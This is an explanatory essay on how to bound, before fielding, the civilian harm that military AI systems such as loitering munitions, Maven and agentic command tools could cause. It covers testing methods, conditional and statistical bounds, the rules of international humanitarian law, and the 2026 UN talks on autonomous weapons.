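# Bounding the consequences of military AI decisions before deployment

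## What it means to bound the consequences of a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, recommend strikes and plan operations, and a few weapons now pick their targets with no person involved. Whoever decides whether to field such a system needs an estimate of how much harm its decisions could do. A consequence bound is a justified statement, made before deployment, that this harm will stay below a stated level under stated conditions. Harm mainly means civilian deaths and injuries and the loss of things civilians depend on, although a fielding authority will also care about friendly casualties and crisis escalation.

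Estimating the consequences of firing an ordinary artillery shell is fairly routine. Engineers can fire many shells and measure where they land and how their fragments spread, and the gunner knows where the gun was pointing. When software picks the target, or advises the person who does, the result also depends on the situations the software is used in, and nobody has a full list of those in advance.

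A current example is Agent Network, which the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) unveiled on June 25, 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". In the department's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials stated that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. They also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The release does not specify an acceptable level of harm or the conditions for using the network. Even if every test result is good, the official who approves the system must still judge from those results what will happen when commanders in three regional commands act on its options under time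 pressure, against an enemy who wants those options to be wrong.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and agents

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), it notes that such a weapon need not be intelligent and cites a count of 49 existing systems that meet the definition. Most such weapons followed simple rules and protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, nearly always under human supervision.

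On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Investigators found that drones of this type carried video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT a fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The Insider reported that operators had sent the drone towards a particular gas station and that its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target on the last stretch. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The whole account comes from the Ukrainian side, and what the software was trained to recognise is harder to establish than the lack of an antenna, which is easy to verify in wreckage.

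A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or options, which a person then approves or rejects. The best-known example is the American Maven Smart System. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to whatever looks abnormal. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons during Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026)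 gives the number of targets and the time saved, but no figure for civilian harm.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Agent Network is the obvious example in command and control, the work of directing forces. It is also decision support, since a commander makes the choice, so the categories overlap. But an agent has discretion over the steps between receiving a goal and presenting that choice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning agent that keeps its history from one session to the next, hands parts of the problem to other agents (one models supply, another strike options) and revises its plans as the situation changes, without being asked. Another agent in the paper's scenarios chooses which sensors to query, and so shapes the information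 the commander relies on.

Stanley testified that one departmental platform had already deployed over 60,000 agents, though the uses he mentioned were legal look-ups rather than strikes. A defence intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them was nearly impossible (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

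### From a model's output to its consequences

Harm from a military AI system comes at the end of a chain of events. A model produces an output, such as a label on an image, a ranked list of targets, or a draft plan. The output leads to an action, either directly, as when a drone dives at a target, or through a person who approves a strike. The action has a physical effect in a place where particular people are. Later effects follow. For example, a damaged power line stops a water pump, families leave, or the enemy hits back or changes how it hides.

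According to published accounts, the Zaporizhzhia strike went wrong partway down this chain. The drone failed to get around a building near the gas station, crashed into a wall and exploded (Kramer, 2026). Its makers could not have learned about that wall, or who was standing near it, from a perfect score at recognising propane tanks. The operators had also put civilians in danger by choosing a gas station, before the recognition software was involved.

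When an AI system supports human decisions, the consequences also depend on the files and people involved. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them students. KEYT reported that outdated intelligence about the site was at least partly to blame and that the failures went back years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, but Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October and that AI's role remained unresolved. Whichever account is right, a test of how well software recognises buildings would not have exposed an old entry in a target file.

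The adversary's response is an even more remote consequence. Early in the campaign, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley treated the attacks as an attempt to hit the computing on which American AI depends. No one could trace the strikes to a single model output, because they were a response to the campaign as a whole, but people who live near a data centre still bear the consequences.

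Tests usually measure the first link. Testers show a classifier (a model that sorts what a sensor sees into categories) images whose contents they know, and count the mistakes. They can also fire the weapon on a range, which adds data on flight and blast, but a range has no passers-by and no enemy with a stake in the result. For agents, even the first link involves many steps. Richard and colleagues argue that established methods judge a single output, whereas an agent's behaviour is a trajectory, a sequence of searches, tool calls and hand-overs in which each step feeds the next. They imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both count as the same type of output, so a tester who samples one example of each type could easily pick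 the harmless one.

### Test and evaluation

In test and evaluation, testing generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation judges that data against stated criteria. Richard and colleagues separate these two jobs from each other and from the decision to field the system, which weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. That decision usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation (in the United States, under the department's own fielding rules). The authority ought to receive an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument linking the two. Richard and colleagues place the problem with agents in the argument. A programme can have clear claims and plenty of sound test data but still lack a good reason to think that the fielded system will behave like the tested one.

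### A loitering munition

An imaginary loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, searches a 10 km by 10 km square for up to 30 minutes and attacks any vehicle that its classifier labels a tank. No one confirms the target. A launcher holds 20 munitions and releases one every five minutes, so it takes a little over an hour and a half to empty. A campaign uses 50 launchers and 1,000 munitions, all with the same software.

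Similar weapons exist. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet, a drone flown by Ukrainian units, can select its target independently once it is over Russian territory. Nine of 13 strikes shown in videos posted by the units were more than 80 km from the front line.

### Kinds of bound

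A worst-case bound is a limit that holds in every situation its assumptions cover. If a launcher holds 20 munitions, it can carry out at most 20 attacks before someone reloads it. This is true whatever its classifier does, so nobody needs to understand the classifier to be sure of it. But such limits are often too loose to be very reassuring. For example, attacks on 20 buses would stay within this one.

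A statistical bound is a limit on how often something happens, stated with a level of confidence. For example, testers might report "with 95% confidence, the classifier labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks". The 95% describes the method used to calculate the limit on this error. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the limits they calculated would lie above the true rate. The claim covers only vehicles and conditions like those in the sample, so a test on dry roads in daylight can't support a figure for snow at night. Testers therefore need to know the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs.

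A conditional bound is a limit that holds only while some named condition is true, and the work behind it gives no assurance that the condition will be true. "Few civilian vehicles are in the search area" is such a condition. Write H for the harm, h for the stated level and C for the condition, and suppose analysts have shown that the probability of H exceeding h, given C, is at most p. If C fails they know nothing, and for all they can say the harm will exceed h every time. The most they can claim overall is

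P(H > h) ≤ p + P(not C).

If p is 1 in 1,000 and the condition fails one time in 20, the overall limit is 5.1%, nearly all of it from cases where the condition fails. A fielding authority given a low conditional figure should therefore ask who checks the condition and how often.

Every bound has conditions, but calling a bound conditional is useful when war can change the condition between the test and the mission, which is usually the case for military AI. Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from testing practice. They extracted 240 test and evaluation practices from 26 documents and found that these do not support broad claims about how an agentic system as a whole will behave. More mature methods may support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays inside a limited mission, that software enforces certain constraints while the agent runs, or that the agent's results vary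 by a known amount from run to run. They ran no experiments and relied on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, so classified programmes may do better.

### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs its task without failing. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, and with what effects, in a given situation. A system can easily have one without the other. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine, which may be highly reliable because it detonates every time a certain weight presses on it. The mine is also predictable in what the ICRC calls a narrow sense, because people know how its mechanism will work. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense of knowing the outcome, because the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. A weapon can also be predictable but unreliable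 if everyone understands its workings and likely effects but it often breaks down.

Like landmines, loitering weapons that home in on radars can work reliably and still have unpredictable consequences. Such a weapon may hit a radar of the right type every time, but its user does not know which radar it will attack, where, or whether civilians will be nearby. If the weapon relies on machine learning, even whether it will hit the right type of target can become unpredictable, because the developer does not know exactly what the model has learned.

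Even if the imaginary munition had a flawless classifier and attacked only tanks, its operators could not say which tank it would attack, and one of the tanks in the square might be parked beside a clinic. The commander's legal duty to foresee effects includes harm the weapon does while working as designed, which a limit on the failure rate does not cover, however tight. The ICRC's partial remedy is to constrain the task, the environment, the area and the length of time. The boundaries of the square and the 30-minute limit therefore matter as much as anything in the software, because a smaller area and a shorter search leave fewer unknown things for the munition to encounter.

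### What a bound on the munition's harm would need

A test of the classifier supplies an error rate on a set of images. To turn that into a limit on harm for one munition, one launcher or the whole campaign, an analyst would need a good deal more:

- The number of vehicles of each kind, civilian ones included, that a munition is likely to see in half an hour.
- The rate at which the classifier labels a civilian vehicle a tank, counted per vehicle met in the field and not per test image, and how far dust, darkness or an unfamiliar make of tractor shifts it.
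- Whether the mistakes are independent. All 1,000 munitions run the same software, so one fault could produce many wrong attacks (a common-cause failure). The average over many campaigns might be the same as with independent mistakes, while a single bad campaign would be far worse.
- The time before anyone notices a mistake, the number of munitions that leave the launchers in the meantime, and whether an operator can call off the ones already in the air.
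- The number of people in or near a vehicle when the warhead goes off, for correct attacks as well as mistaken ones, and for munitions that hit a wall on the way.
- What the enemy does once it has seen the weapon at work. It could build decoys, or move its tanks in among houses.

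## What a commander must be able to foresee

Commanders have a legal reason to want the information in that list. International humanitarian law, the law on how parties to an armed conflict may fight, requires the people who plan and launch an attack to judge its effects beforehand. The main rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out. They are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the treaty. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains what each rule means for users of autonomous weapons.

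### What the rules require someone to know

Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships contribute by their nature, so their status is fairly stable. A hotel contributes only while troops are staying there, and a lorry only while it carries soldiers. An attacker therefore needs to know what the object is and what the enemy will be using it for when the weapon strikes. The status of people is even harder to foresee, since a soldier can surrender, and so gain protection, within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the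 law.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". The attacker makes the comparison in advance and must include any indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, however distant in time or place. This includes a water pump stopping because a strike cut its power line. To make the comparison, someone has to know roughly who will be near the target at the time of the strike and what destroying it would be worth at that point in the campaign.

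The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do whatever is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. They must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. The duty continues after launch, so they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. They must also rely on up-to-date information, which seems not to have happened in the Minab strike, whatever part Maven played. According to the ICRC, a weapon's speed does not excuse skipping a precaution. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, the commander may have to use it.

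Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, and so needs to know how it behaves across a class of situations, while a commander needs to know how it will behave in one place on one day. A favourable review doesn't establish that a particular attack would be lawful, because people can use lawful weapons unlawfully.

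When software only recommends a target, a person can still apply the three rules to that target shortly before the strike. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific object, time or place, so they must finish the legal assessment before activating it. The ICRC concludes that the attack begins at activation. By then the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC limits this to relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, so the requirement seems weaker than a full worst-case bound.

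Whoever launches the imaginary munition from the previous section must therefore consider everything that could pass for a tank in 100 square kilometres over the next half hour. If a real tank is next to a clinic, the munition cannot weigh harm to the clinic against the value of hitting the tank. The commander must know beforehand that no tank in the area is near such a place, or that the harm would not be excessive if one were. The commander must also consider what the munition could strike by mistake. In one of the ICRC's examples, a user activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC calls this an indiscriminate attack, meaning one of a nature to strike military and civilian things without distinction.

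It is unclear how likely a mistake has to be before a commander should reasonably expect it. Suppose the classifier labels 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks, and each munition passes 20 civilian vehicles and no real tanks. The chance that a given munition attacks a civilian vehicle is then

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

A campaign of 1,000 munitions can be expected to produce about 20 such attacks. A commander who treats each launch as a separate attack can say that a mistake is unlikely, but one who treats the whole campaign as a single attack has to expect several. The ICRC considers it an attack each time a weapon selects and engages a target, but acknowledges that others disagree. Until lawyers settle this, the same test result can support different legal conclusions.

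### The argument against unpredictable weapons

Critics of autonomous weapons have built an argument on these rules:

1. To attack lawfully, people must anticipate the effects of the attack and limit them.
2. To anticipate the effects of an autonomous weapon, they must be able to predict how it will behave in its surroundings.
3. Nobody can predict some autonomous weapons in this way.
4. Therefore, nobody may use those weapons.

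The ICRC (2021) traced the risks of autonomous weapons to "difficulties in anticipating and limiting their effects". Its 2026 paper concludes that if a weapon's design makes it so opaque that users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, using it is "tantamount to blind firing" and the weapon is unlawful in all circumstances. The paper also concludes that a commander may not use a generally acceptable weapon in a particular place if they cannot sufficiently predict its effects there. The ICRC wants a treaty that states both prohibitions.

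In 2019 the ICRC distinguished between predicting the process by which a system works and predicting the outcome. A landmine, for example, works by a predictable process but has unpredictable outcomes. The outcomes of every autonomous weapon are unpredictable to a degree, because its surroundings trigger it. Requiring fully predictable outcomes would therefore rule out the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles, which hardly anyone wants to ban. Requiring only a predictable process would rule out too little, since simple rule-based weapons would pass and so would the anti-personnel mine, which most states agreed to ban in 1997. The ICRC avoids both results by asking whether users can *sufficiently* understand, predict and explain the effects. Most of the disagreement is about how much is sufficient.

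Governments broadly accept step 1, at least on paper. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would prohibit using such weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The group had provisionally agreed on that wording. But it's less clear what the attacker has to anticipate. The law requires a force to direct each attack at a specific military objective. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) considers it unclear how to interpret that phrase for weapons that work from pre-programmed target profiles. If "any tank in this square" is specific enough, a commander has much less to foresee than if the objective must be one particular tank.

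Step 2 is false if it means that users must predict which target the weapon will choose. PAX's *Increasing complexity* (2023) explains that some older autonomous systems raised far fewer legal concerns because they stay in one place, respond to simple target profiles, and have an operator on site who can switch them off if the situation changes. A ship's crew does not know which missile its gun will fire at, but can often see that nothing else is in range. The crew can therefore predict the possible results, and the law is about results. Once civilians are in range, the results depend on how the classifier labels them and on who is near the target, so the user needs to predict both.

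### Whether unpredictability is inherent

Step 3 is a claim about technology that people have defended in stronger and weaker versions. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ethicist Wallach (2016) told delegates at the UN talks that such weapons are inherently unpredictable. Wallach classed them as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally behave in ways nobody expected and can reorganise themselves suddenly when they pass a tipping point. Such systems fail through human error, design flaws, rare events whose likelihood people misjudged or never considered, and what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", disasters in which nobody does anything wrong.

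Wallach argued that only exhaustive testing could reveal whether a system of this kind will misbehave, and that such testing is very costly or impossible. Every software fix can alter behaviour elsewhere and so requires another round of tests, which no military could afford for a weapon it constantly upgrades. Wallach thought it impossible to retest a system that keeps learning. He concluded that states should prohibit such weapons broadly, perhaps with a few exceptions.

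The talk gave no measurements, and probably not every autonomous weapon is a complex adaptive system. A gun that fires at anything fast and metallic on a collision course is not obviously one. Wallach also said that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable and that predictability comes only in degrees, which people can in theory express as probabilities. This undercuts any sharp division between predictable and unpredictable weapons. He measured risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, so he worried far more about an autonomous ballistic missile than about an autonomous machine gun.

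In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that learning software is so complex that even the most advanced computer scientists cannot foresee what weapons using it will decide. That may well be true of individual decisions, but testers can estimate how often a classifier errs without knowing which image it will get wrong next, provided the test images resemble those it will process in use.

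In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues named this difficulty the "predictability problem". *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, summarises it as people's limited ability to predict with certainty how an autonomous weapon, or an AI system more broadly, will behave once deployed. They note that mathematicians have been proving limits on the prediction of artificial systems since the 1950s. One result they cite is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Engineers can still often prove things about a particular program that they designed to be simple. The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep the critical parts of a weapon simple, but it doesn't establish that a given weapon is unpredictable.

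The ICRC discusses swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another and can behave in ways that none of their members would alone. Any prediction about a swarm would have to rest on probability distributions tied to the inputs people expect. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander with only such distributions could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. If this objection applied to probabilities in general, no statistical bound could satisfy the law, and much ordinary gunnery would be legally doubtful too. The objection is more convincing against probabilities that nobody can estimate well because the inputs in war may be quite different from the expected ones.

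### Grading unpredictability as a risk

Blanchard, Taddeo and colleagues propose grading the risk instead of sorting weapons into two classes. They argue that the ICRC's 2021 recommendation that "unpredictable autonomous weapon systems should be expressly ruled out" would be hard to apply because predictability is a spectrum. At one end are mechanical systems that hardly adapt to anything, and at the other are systems so unpredictable that no military would want them. Real weapons are unlikely to be at either end, so a regulator would have to draw the line somewhere in between.

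The framework, which comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN's climate science body), divides risk into four determinants: the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures that reduce the risk (the "response"). For the loitering munition, the hazard would include the classifier and the size of the warhead. The people and vehicles in the square are exposed, and a family that cannot afford to leave is more vulnerable than one that can. The response would include the 30-minute limit and any link for calling the munition off. These factors can also trigger one another, as when one malfunction leads to a chain of unintended attacks.

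Assessors combine the likelihood and severity of harm, then compare the result with the risk a community is willing to accept. They also record how good their background knowledge is, meaning the data, assumptions and expert agreement behind the estimates. This record matters a lot for military AI because two weapons may both have an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000, one from thousands of realistic trials and the other from a simulation that nobody has compared with a battlefield. An assessor who reported only the rate would be treating the two weapons as equally safe.

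Grading still requires prediction, because somebody has to estimate the likelihoods. It also leaves open whose willingness to take risks should count. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested parties to decide, but admit that the relevant community is difficult to define for a weapon that crosses borders. The state that fields the munition gains the military advantage, while many of the people in the square belong to neither army and have no say. An unlawful attack, such as one on a school, remains unlawful even if the programme as a whole causes little harm and gets a low overall score.

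The framework suggests a more basic objection, that predictability is the wrong thing to regulate. Blanchard and colleagues say that people should not judge predictability in isolation, because a highly unpredictable system with negligible impact might be acceptable under some conditions. A weapon that reliably destroyed every vehicle on a road would be entirely predictable but, on most roads, unlawful, because the law forbids certain effects. The ICRC seems to accept part of this objection, since even for weapons that are predictable enough it wants separate limits on targets, duration and area, and a ban on those that target people.

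Still, a commander can't limit a weapon's effects without anticipating them to some extent. The best version of the argument therefore requires less than its wording suggests. The commander must be able to predict the most harm this weapon could do in this place and period, but not each thing it will do. Blanchard and colleagues note that an AI system's unpredictability is always bounded, because its hardware and software limit what it can do. A munition with a small warhead and fuel for half an hour cannot flatten a town, however strangely its classifier behaves. The most harm it could do may still be too much, and for a munition over a busy town it probably is.

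### Artillery and soldiers

Artillery passes this test in many places and fails it in others. A gunner cannot predict where a particular shell will land, but can predict how shells tend to scatter around the aiming point. This probability distribution is well founded because the next shell will obey the same physics as those fired in trials. The gunner also chose the aiming point and can find out what is around it. If the scatter covers an apartment block, the gunner may be unable to keep the effects within the law, and the familiarity of the weapon is no defence. Users of precision-guided bombs have a similar duty. The ICRC says they need to understand whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser to judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy may be jamming the signal or laying smoke.

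The munition's uncertainty is more worrying than that of shells, which scatter around a place somebody picked. The munition may strike any object in the square that matches its profile, and the enemy has some control over which objects those are. Its users would need evidence about how the classifier behaves among those objects that is as good as the data on shell scatter, and that evidence is much harder to get.

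Human soldiers would fail a strict test of predictability. A commander who sends out a patrol cannot say whom its members will shoot at, or inspect how they decide. Soldiers also learn on the job and get tired and frightened. If opacity alone made a means of fighting unlawful, armies could not use infantry. One reply is that soldiers have legal duties of their own. The rolling text states the common position that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A soldier who sees a child in a doorway is bound to reassess at that moment, so the commander does not have to settle the lawfulness of every shot before the patrol leaves. With an autonomous weapon, nobody reassesses after activation unless a supervisor is watching and can intervene, so the commander has to foresee more in advance.

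This explains why the law treats the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that soldiers cause less harm. Blanchard and colleagues accept that automated target recognition might reduce harm to civilians or increase it. Good evidence that a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions would be a strong humanitarian reason to prefer it. Its user would still need to anticipate the effects of the attack, and that evidence would help.

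### The 2026 UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its expert group worked on the elements of a possible instrument.

Apart from the prohibition in step 1, the December 2025 draft says states "should" ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including through limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. It does not define "adequately", and it does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". It also says states "should" ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and "should" carry out testing, with realistic simulations.

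The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a later, more explicit draft from July, which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as well as testing in realistic and variable operational environments. The ICRC saw these requirements as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. However, the draft no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC asked states to add both the restriction and the ban.

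The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can select and engage a target without an operator's intervention.

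EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, the combination that carries out an attack may change from one engagement to the next, so an Article 36 reviewer can't necessarily know in advance what the weapon system consists of. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a review because it could feed data to one. On that reading, some software now classed as decision support could need review too.

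The treaty's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule let a few powers block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Even on Russia's view, the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply, so commanders on every side must still anticipate the effects of their attacks. For now, each state's reviewers and commanders decide how predictable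 a weapon has to be.

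## Why the situations cannot all be listed, and what can be declared instead

Reviewers and commanders who must decide whether a weapon is predictable enough will rely mainly on tests, and each test puts the weapon in one situation. War produces far more situations than anyone can stage. Testers of ordinary software have long had the same problem and deal with it by picking a few cases to represent the rest.

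### How testers pick a few cases

Richard and colleagues describe the usual testing techniques. In equivalence partitioning, testers group inputs they expect the system to treat alike, then test one or two from each group. Boundary value analysis concentrates tests at the edges of those groups, where programming mistakes tend to show up. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors at a time, such as every pairing of weather type and ground type.

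Grouping and edge-testing work well for the software that keeps the imaginary munition inside its 10 km square. The software should treat all points inside the square the same way, and all points outside it the same way. Testers can try a few points well inside, a few far outside, and several just either side of the line, where a programmer may have written "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". They can also read the code to confirm that nothing else affects the result. After that, a few dozen tests are good evidence about every point on the map, as long as the munition determines its position correctly.

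The classifier is harder to test because so many things could affect what the camera sees. Suppose the testers settle on ten factors with four levels each:

| Factor | Levels | Who or what mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Object in view | tank, lorry, bus, tractor | whatever is in the square |
| Light | midday, low sun, dusk, night | launch crew |
| Weather | clear, rain, snow, dust | nature |
| Viewing angle | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° | flight path |
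| Distance | very near, near, middling, far | flight path |
| Camera | clean, dirty, wet, shaking | upkeep and flight |
| Ground | field, wood, village, town | the enemy, for its own vehicles |
| Movement | parked, slow, fast, in convoy | the enemy, for its own vehicles |
| Concealment | none, branches, netting, half behind a wall | the enemy, for its own vehicles |
| Neighbours | none, military vehicles, civilian vehicles, people on foot | the enemy, for its own vehicles |

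That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one test flight every ten minutes, day and night, trying them all would take almost 20 years.

Combinatorial testing needs far fewer flights. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, and each flight can test only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 flights. Covering every triple takes at least 4³ = 64. So few are needed because each flight tests one pair of levels for each of the 45 pairs of factors. With ten factors, some combinations must be repeated, which raises the minimum to between 19 and 24 flights for pairs and between 76 and 112 for triples, according to tables by Colbourn et al. (2010). Even 112 flights would take less than a day.

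Testers accept such a drastic cut because most failures in ordinary software depend on only one or two parameters, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in studies from 1999 to 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, which a test of all pairs could detect. In a later bulletin, NIST (2016) knew of no failure that had involved more than six parameters. A test of triples could still miss a fault that depends on five parameters, so testers typically use such sets alongside other methods, such as random sampling, according to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019).

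### What coverage shows about an image classifier

If the classifier gives the right label in all 112 tests, the testers know that no pair or triple of the listed levels makes it fail every time. The tests would catch a classifier that always mistook tractors in snow for tanks, but they are much less likely to catch one that does so occasionally. Each pair of levels appears in about seven of the 112 tests, so a fault that affects one in ten images of tractors in snow has roughly an even chance (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%) of going unnoticed.

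In the square example, testers could read the code that defines the boundary and see why one point stands for its neighbours. A trained classifier has no such line of code to show whether one image of "a tractor in snow at dusk" can stand for the countless others that fit the description. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) warns that, for complex images, the inputs that receive the same label may not form groups that testers can manage.

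Testers also have to divide continuous factors such as viewing angle into levels, and those levels may not suit the model. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken from four angles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle and 26% when it was 45° away. The same 15° change reduced accuracy by different amounts depending on the starting angle. A network trained at 30° scored 71% at 45°, but one trained at 45° scored only 42% at 60°. The data included no angles between the four tested, so the experiment can't show how accurate a network would be at 52°, for example.

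A coverage score does not measure how often a system will err in the field. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) observes that the common approaches measure how much of the input space the tests cover, but not whether the data follow the distribution they should. The munition's 112 tests give dust storms about as much weight as clear days. A classifier that passes 110 of them might therefore err more or less often than 2 in 112 in the field, depending on how often each condition occurs there.

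Counting combinations is probably more useful for checking what a model was trained on. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network saw 30 of the 40 vehicle types at the test angle during training and the other ten only at an angle 45° away. It identified those ten correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had seen no vehicle at the test angle. It labeled nearly 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types. With only two factors, vehicle type and angle, anyone who listed the pairs in the training data would have found the gap before the test.

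### Missing factors and a hostile enemy

The table of ten factors lists only what somebody expected to matter. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) states the problem this way: "We cannot measure what we do not know to measure". It gives changed uniforms as an example of something that can make recognition worse as a war goes on, but reports no measurements.

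Shaya measured an influence that is easy to overlook. He blacked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left. The network still identified the right vehicle from the surroundings 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. He then trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three that were more cluttered. Accuracy fell from 97% on the training scenes to 23% on the new ones. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes to 31%, so misleading backgrounds explain a small part of the drop, and the rest is unexplained. The munition's classifier might lose less accuracy, because telling tanks from everything else is easier than telling 40 vehicle types apart. But even a tester who listed "ground" as a factor would have had little reason to suspect that the network was using the ground to identify the vehicle.

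Sometimes testers can discover a missing factor from the errors themselves. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can test every possible image. They used AI models to group test images by their surroundings and describe each group in words, so that testers could see where errors were concentrated. The method found blur and other flaws that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. On military vehicles, its descriptions overlapped, and the researchers do not consider it ready to replace human checking. It can also only find conditions present in the images testers already have.

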